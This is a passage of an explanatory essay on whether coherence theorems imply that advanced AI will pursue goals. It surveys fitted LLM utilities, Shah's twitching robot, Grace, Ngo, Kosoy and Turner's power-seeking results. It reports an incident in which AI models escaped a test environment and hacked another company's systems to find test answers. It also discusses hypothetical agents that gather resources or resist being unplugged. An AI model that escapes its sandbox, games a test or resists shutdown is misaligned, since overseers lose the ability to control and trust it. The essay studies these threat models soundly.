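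Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with 25% if the model had chosen at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

Mazeika and colleagues report how accurately the utilities predict test comparisons, and this accuracy rises with model size. But they don't explain how they separated the test comparisons from those used to fit the utilities, so it is unclear whether the utilities predict new choices. They describe such a split only for an experiment on changing a model's preferences, where they set aside a fifth of the questions.

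A follow-up paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), set aside 5% of all pairs before fitting the utilities, or between 459 and 701 pairs for each subject area. The fitted utilities predicted at least 85% of the choices on those pairs in all 28 combinations of model and subject area.

This shows that the utilities do more than record answers, but it is a fairly easy test, because the models had already compared each outcome in a held-out pair with many other outcomes. If a model prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to a parrot, it is unsurprising that it prefers the horse to the parrot.

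Free-form questions are more like the blocked corridor. Mazeika and colleagues asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a museum fire, without listing the options. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which leaves many choices that the utilities don't predict.

### Disputes about the fitted utilities

Forcing a model to choose may create preferences that it doesn't otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended. When the models stated their preferences directly, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral in this way.

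When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" was how it expressed indifference. Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as a 50–50 preference, which made the utilities fit the models' other choices better.

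That works for options of equal value. It works less well for "it depends", which may mean that the model would choose differently with more information, or that it has no settled way to compare the options.

The results also depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same across seven languages, different wordings and different labels for the options. But *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found choices can vary with the order of the options, the persona a model adopts and the way researchers present the task. That research also found that elicited preferences don't always predict what models do later.

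Choices with consequences may be a better guide to a model's later behaviour than what it says it prefers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their utilities from those choices. These utilities described the models' subsequent actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

The title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one ranking may not be enough either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure on a different task. They gave six models a description of what a person wanted and had them estimate how much that person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. The answers had large, persistent inconsistencies that no single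 utility function could reproduce. Because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, these results don't show that the models' own choices are equally inconsistent.

### Why this fit can fail

Dewey's construction could not produce a negative result like that. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. If a model strictly prefers one outcome in each pair, there are $2^{124{,}750}$ possible patterns of preference. Only $500!$ of them, or about $2^{3{,}767}$, are consistent rankings, and these are the only patterns that a utility function over outcomes can reproduce exactly.

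If a model chose between each pair of outcomes by tossing a coin and always stuck to the result, no ranking of the outcomes would predict much more than half of its choices. The matching utility would predict all of them, because each question belongs to a different history and the utility assigns 1 to whatever the model answers there. It would still predict every choice if the answers depended on the order of the options or the language of the question.

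The fitted utilities don't have this freedom because the kayak must have the same utility in all 499 of its comparisons. We can estimate that utility from a few comparisons, and any of the others could then show that the estimate is wrong. We could prevent this by giving the kayak a separate utility for each alternative, as Herb did with his Fiat shares. The function would then fit every model, but we could no longer use the answers to one set of questions to predict the answers to the next.

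## What the result means for arguments that AI will pursue goals

Dewey included his proof to explain why he couldn't identify a pattern of behaviour common to all utility maximisers. The same point later became important in a debate about the dangers of advanced AI. According to one popular argument, such systems will maximise expected utility and will therefore pursue goals, gathering resources and resisting being switched off in the process.

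### The argument from exploitation

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to do many of the same things, such as acquiring resources and protecting their utility functions from modification. These are called convergent instrumental goals because they are useful for almost any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made a related argument in a 2016 talk and later in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). He relied on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that agents with inconsistent preferences do badly by their own standards. Money pumps are the best-known example.

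The argument at issue has four steps:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better.
2. If we could spot such a mistake in an agent much more intelligent than we are, the agent could spot it too, and would correct it if that was worth the trouble.
3. So a very intelligent agent will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser.
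4. Expected-utility maximisers are dangerous unless their utility functions are almost exactly right.

### The twitching robot

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, disputed the fourth step. He used the per-step matching utility to show that every policy maximises some utility function over histories, so if all maximisers were dangerous, every possible agent would be too, including a robot that only twitches.

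He gave two more examples: an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and one that follows a policy with a randomly chosen action for each possible history. None of the three agents seems to be pursuing a goal. It is also hard to see how anyone could exploit them, since they don't seem to want anything they could lose.

The danger depends on which utility function the robot maximises. Suppose its battery lasts for ten actions, and one step at a charger refills it. In a run of a hundred steps, a robot that only twitches will twitch ten times and stop. A robot that maximised its number of twitches would go to the charger on every tenth step except the last, and would twitch 91 times. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging the charger. Under the original matching utility, however, a single visit to the charger lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the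 best plan is to twitch until the battery runs out. When a commenter worried that a twitching agent might seize resources to keep itself going, Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine trying to maximise its twitching would be a threat. But a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator isn't trying to maximise anything.

The same is true of the worry that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. Suppose a function should give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others, but by mistake it also gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst result of this slight error is a sore toe. A mistake about a broad concept, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, could do much more harm.

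One could object that a twitching robot isn't intelligent, and that only intelligent agents matter here. Shah replied that the robot could be intelligent, because some part of it might predict the future very accurately and work out how to bring about various outcomes without ever affecting what the motors do. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but the argument was supposed to work without relying on facts about what people would build.

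He later illustrated the gap another way, by imagining a world without chance in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. Most of the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions concern gambles, so in this world they would require little more than transitivity, meaning that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The AI would presumably be at least as dangerous there as in our world. If the theorem were what showed the danger, we should be able to derive the danger from transitivity alone, which seems absurd.

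A researcher who co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* accepted Shah's conclusion but thought that much of the original argument could still hold once physical limits were considered. With two actions and two observations, there are about $10^{80}$ possible histories of 133 cycles, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build a machine that looks up an unrelated random action for each one. Shah answered that the randomly twitching robot is easy to build. Physical limits rule out most arbitrary policies, but some policies without a goal are simple enough to build.

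### What Shah did not claim

Shah distinguished the claim that intelligence by itself implies having goals from the claim that people are likely to build AI systems with goals. His essay rejects only the first claim. A year later he wrote that he expected people to build goal-directed agents, and that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks with rewards, would probably produce them. He also expected most agents that explicitly represent a utility function to be goal-directed, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

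So his argument shouldn't by itself make anyone much less worried about AI, though it rules out one way of supporting the worry. Anyone who thinks advanced AI will pursue goals needs a premise about how people will build it or what they will want it for, and that premise could be false.

### Would a capable agent have to maximise expected utility?

Other critics doubted the earlier steps. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that even if advanced AI will avoid exploitation, we can't infer from this that it will act as if it were maximising expected utility. He still thought we could learn something about how to model such systems from the way the argument fails.

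*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reviews the theorems that people usually cite and argues that none of them states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't state that an agent will lose anything if its preferences violate the theorem's conditions.

An agent with incomplete preferences shows how the two can come apart. Suppose it can't compare a piano with a holiday. It prefers the holiday with £10 to the holiday alone, but the £10 doesn't settle the comparison with the piano. If it is willing to swap any two things it can't compare, we can exploit it:

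- It starts with the holiday and £10, and swaps them for the piano.
- It then swaps the piano for the holiday alone, and has lost £10.

Suppose the agent also refuses anything worse than an option it has already given up. It still swaps the holiday and £10 for the piano, but it won't then swap the piano for the holiday alone, because it once had the holiday and £10. It no longer loses the £10 this way, but its preferences are as incomplete as before. If the piano had the same utility as the holiday both with and without the £10, the £10 would have to be worth nothing.

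The rule makes the agent's choices depend on what it did earlier, so we can still describe its behaviour with a utility function over histories. If any utility function will do, the exploitation argument's conclusion that advanced AI will look like a maximiser is true but uninformative. The conclusion becomes informative if only the agent's final possessions may count, but then this agent is a counterexample.

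An exploitable agent loses money only if someone offers it trades that exploit it, so an agent that rarely gets such offers may have little reason to change.

### Theorems about agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed one of the complexity measures discussed earlier, reviewed Shah's essay a year after it appeared. She agreed with its core argument but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. She read him as using the coherence arguments to show that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for it.

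Suppose a hospital wants only to save as many lives as possible. It spends £1 million on a treatment that saves one person and turns down a programme that would have saved ten for the same price. A coherence argument can identify this as a mistake, but only because we assumed what the hospital wants. If the hospital instead wanted to use that particular treatment, whatever the result, its choice would not be a mistake.

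Yudkowsky's 2019 article supports this reading. He writes that pure logic has not shown that all apples have the same utility, because someone may prefer particular apples. Shah noted that in the 2016 talk, the AI also has "objects of concern" because its programmers gave it some. He complained that listeners easily miss this assumption and conclude that the theorem alone supplies the goals.

Kosoy thought that knowing an agent maximises expected utility is of limited use. Her own model of learning agents hardly looks like utility maximisation. She concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions under which to study goal-directed agents. She considered those agents the main source of danger from AI, but also the most straightforward protection against it, since defending the world against a hostile AI would require sophisticated long-term plans.

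Shah doubted that the ability to plan leads to convergent instrumental goals. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes but doesn't try to acquire resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a map that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world. She argued that any sufficiently sophisticated model will imply that resources are useful. She also thought it made little difference whether the AI or a person carries out the plan, because a person who blindly follows instructions they can't understand is effectively an extension of the AI.

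Her reply shows that such a system would know resources are useful. Whether it would try to get them depends on what its plans are for, which was the question at issue.

Another participant pointed out that chess programs had become superhuman without shutting down other programs to free up computing power. Someone else described how one might do so. Suppose a chess program learns how widely to search at each stage of a game. Very wide searches early on could use up the computer's memory, causing the operating system to close other programs. The chess program could then search more deeply and play better, and training would reinforce the early wide searches. It would have gained resources without representing that other programs exist. The example is hypothetical, but it is a reason not to assume that a program is safe because it has no plan to gain resources.

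### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, raised two objections to how people used Shah's argument. The first is that the argument concerns what is logically possible, while what matters is how likely different kinds of behaviour are. Coherence arguments could make goal-directed AI much more probable without ruling out any other behaviour.

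Her second objection is that an agent whose behaviour can be described as coherent may still be incoherent inside. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for evenings only, when the original membership cost $5. A utility function chosen to match this sequence can make it optimal. But if the assistant actually chooses by weighing money against access to the gym, and weighs them inconsistently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

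Two agents that behave the same way now may therefore behave differently later, depending on what produces the behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other wants to go out but can't agree on the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

She describes three ways incoherence could lead to change. An agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. The makers have an incentive to correct it even if its own preferences are consistent. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together have wasted money.

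Grace also argues that these changes will usually make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose an agent will give up to 15 blue balls for a red one but will also give up a red one for 10 blue balls, so it can lose 5 blue balls each time it gets a red ball and trades it back. It could become consistent by settling on an exchange rate of about 12 blue balls for a red one, or by coming to value the exact sequence of trades it was going to make anyway. The first change is much smaller and leaves the agent pursuing roughly what it pursued before, with less waste.

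This is plausible but unproven. Grace says nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. People still make some inconsistent choices about gambles, even after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Others disputed whether greater ability brings greater coherence at all. One argument for the link is that developers searching for programs that can do many difficult things will tend to select coherent ones. An argument against it is that much of what makes people capable seems different from what makes them consistent, and may even conflict with it.

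The pressure also requires a system to have preferences that could conflict, and a robot whose motors run on random numbers has none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary published two weeks after Grace's essay, likewise concludes that a system faces some pressure towards goals if it is at least minimally goal-directed to begin with.

Shah accepted most of this. He and Grace agreed that coherence arguments might lead an agent with weak or conflicting goals to pursue its goals consistently. He thought the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, was weaker. In 2021 he wrote that it was questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

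### Health points

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought that Grace hadn't solved the main problem. Shah had shown that the behavioural notion of utility maximisation is too weak, because it applies to every agent. Grace appealed to preferences inside the agent but didn't define them precisely. In a footnote, she suggested that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again defines preferences by behaviour.

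Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game. A character loses points with each injury and dies at zero. We could prove theorems about health points in some class of games, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points, or that we know what it would mean to give them more.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that theorems about health points could be very useful. If doctors could assign points to patients and show that the best way to allocate treatment depended on those points, medicine would have made progress, even without a definition of "damage". Ngo agreed that the idea might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but said it wouldn't help them design an artificial liver, because health points don't describe the cells and metabolic pathways that make up a liver. He thought that researchers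 make a similar mistake when they reason about how to build AI in terms of utilities, and that they need to understand how concepts, instincts and desires work together in the agent's thinking.

Another commenter hoped to keep utility functions but restrict them using assumptions about how agents think. A function that rewards only one exact trajectory would then not count as a goal. Ngo was doubtful, because early AI researchers had spent decades trying to translate human concepts into formal symbols, with poor results.

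Experiments since then have begun to fill this gap. The Sokoban networks described earlier contain plans, but the network in which researchers traced route values has no single score for the whole puzzle. This supports Ngo's suspicion that an agent can pursue a goal without containing anything much like a single utility function.

### Does training remove arbitrary preferences?

In 2026 Yudkowsky commented under Shah's essay that it completely missed how Yudkowsky's own argument worked. He wrote that strategies that run in circles get lower grades in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for the history in which it circles, but training would "crush out" such preferences. He thought evolution had done the same to animals, and that this is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

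Yudkowsky cited a recent incident as support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. He argued that AI systems with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

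Suppose we train the agent that pays to move between states A, B and C. Each run lasts five steps, and the agent scores 10 points for ending in C, minus 1 for each penny it spends.

| Strategy | Grade from A | Grade from B | Grade from C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 5 | −5 | −5 | −1.7 |
| Move twice, then stay | 8 | −2 | −2 | 1.3 |
| Go to C and stay there | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

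Each of the three strategies maximises its own matching utility function, but a training process that favours high grades will keep only the third. So Yudkowsky is right that the existence of a matching utility function doesn't make a behaviour likely.

If every training run started in A, however, the second and third strategies would get the same grade, although only the third adapts to where the agent is. Which agents training favours therefore depends partly on how varied the runs are and partly on what is graded. If the grader took off points for using a forbidden route, whatever the result, training would favour agents that respond to how they reach C as well as whether they reach it.

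A commenter replying to Yudkowsky divided the argument into two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, which we have to give a reason to believe. The second is that a highly competent agent will pursue convergent instrumental goals if outcomes are what matters to it. On this view, Shah's point was only that the argument needs both parts. The commenter thought that developers training AI by grading outcomes was a perfectly good reason to believe the first part, and strongly expected future AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and the exception might be important for anyone trying to make AI safe.

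Another participant objected that Shah's defenders were using the term "coherence arguments" too narrowly. The participant said the term had always covered a wide range of reasoning, including Yudkowsky's point about training, so the essay's title was misleading. The first commenter answered that a prediction about what AI developers will do is a different kind of claim from a result about what consistent preferences imply.

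He gave the example of a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils don't care how much fake money they end up with, but they love to make a share price show a funny number such as 666. Easy profits will be everywhere, and nobody will take them. The other participant replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who traded consistently. This is Grace's third route, competition, which works if at least some traders care about the money, or happen to act as though they did, and if traders who lose their money also lose their influence.

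The disagreement is partly about what Yudkowsky assumes. *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* says he expects superintelligent AI to care only about outcomes by default, and traces several of his other views to this expectation, including that it is unnatural for an AI to accept correction. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had never said all of a superintelligence's preferences would be about future outcomes. An agent might care about both outcomes and how it acts, and how far it pursues convergent instrumental goals would then depend on how it weighs the two.

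### Counting goals

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, took a more mathematical approach and asked how many maximisers seek resources, rather than whether all of them do. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, which discusses a 2019 argument between well-known AI researchers, he complains that nobody recognised this as the question. He argues that we should ask how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and our beliefs about what an agent's objective might be.

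Earlier, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved that an agent will use extra resources if they let it reach a strictly higher utility. In their example, the agent doesn't care what happens in one region of the world, perhaps the one where people live, but can use that region's resources to get more of what it wants elsewhere. The theorem doesn't imply that the twitching robot will use extra resources, because they don't raise its matching utility.

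Turner's theorems don't need that assumption. They assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. They show that if the agent cares enough about the distant future, optimal policies tend to lead to parts of the environment from which it can reach more final states. Twitching or doing nothing is still optimal for a minority of reward functions.

For example, a robot might act twice, choosing left or right each time. If it first goes left, it locks itself in a cupboard, and its second action makes no difference. If it first goes right, its second action can take it to the kitchen or the garden.

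| First action | Second action | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Cupboard |
| Left | Right | Cupboard |
| Right | Left | Kitchen |
| Right | Right | Garden |

Suppose utility depends only on the final state, and we choose the three states' utilities independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so the cupboard is best with probability 1/3 and the robot stays free with probability 2/3. The robot doesn't need to value freedom for its own sake to stay free, because most goals require it.

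If utility depends on the whole history of actions and observations, each of the four possible histories is equally likely to be the best, and two of them begin in the cupboard. The robot therefore locks itself in with probability 1/2, so it no longer tends to keep its options open. Turner found the same when he extended his theory to histories in 2021.

The gap grows with the length of the run. With ten actions, 512 histories follow each choice of first action. If every sequence of moves outside leads to a different place, a random utility function over final states favours staying free with probability 512/513, or about 99.8%. A random function over histories still favours it half the time, because it can assign a different utility to each of the 512 ways of pushing against the cupboard wall. The matching utility for a robot that locks itself in is a function over histories.

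If utility can depend on observations but not on actions, the two cupboard histories again count as one outcome, provided the robot sees the same darkness in both. There are then three possible outcomes, and the robot stays free with probability 2/3.

The even split relies on a deterministic environment and on every history having the same number of actions. If going left switched the robot off and ended the run, that side would have only one history, and two out of three random utility functions over histories would favour staying on. So allowing utility to depend on actions doesn't remove every reason to avoid shutdown. Whether this reason remains depends on whether we count a switched-off agent as still having choices. The per-step matching utility similarly gave different results for agents that can quit.

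Turner's theorems also don't describe how developers choose goals. Nobody draws an AI's rewards independently for each state, and Turner acknowledged that someone could use this to resist his conclusion. He thought it mattered little, because we can still learn a lot from the result about the pressures on an agent that optimises. He also noted that the result holds in some form for any distribution of rewards, although we can't then know in advance which final states the agent will favour. If developers gave high reward to staying in the cupboard, for instance, most of the goals they chose would keep the robot there, however many rooms it could reach outside.
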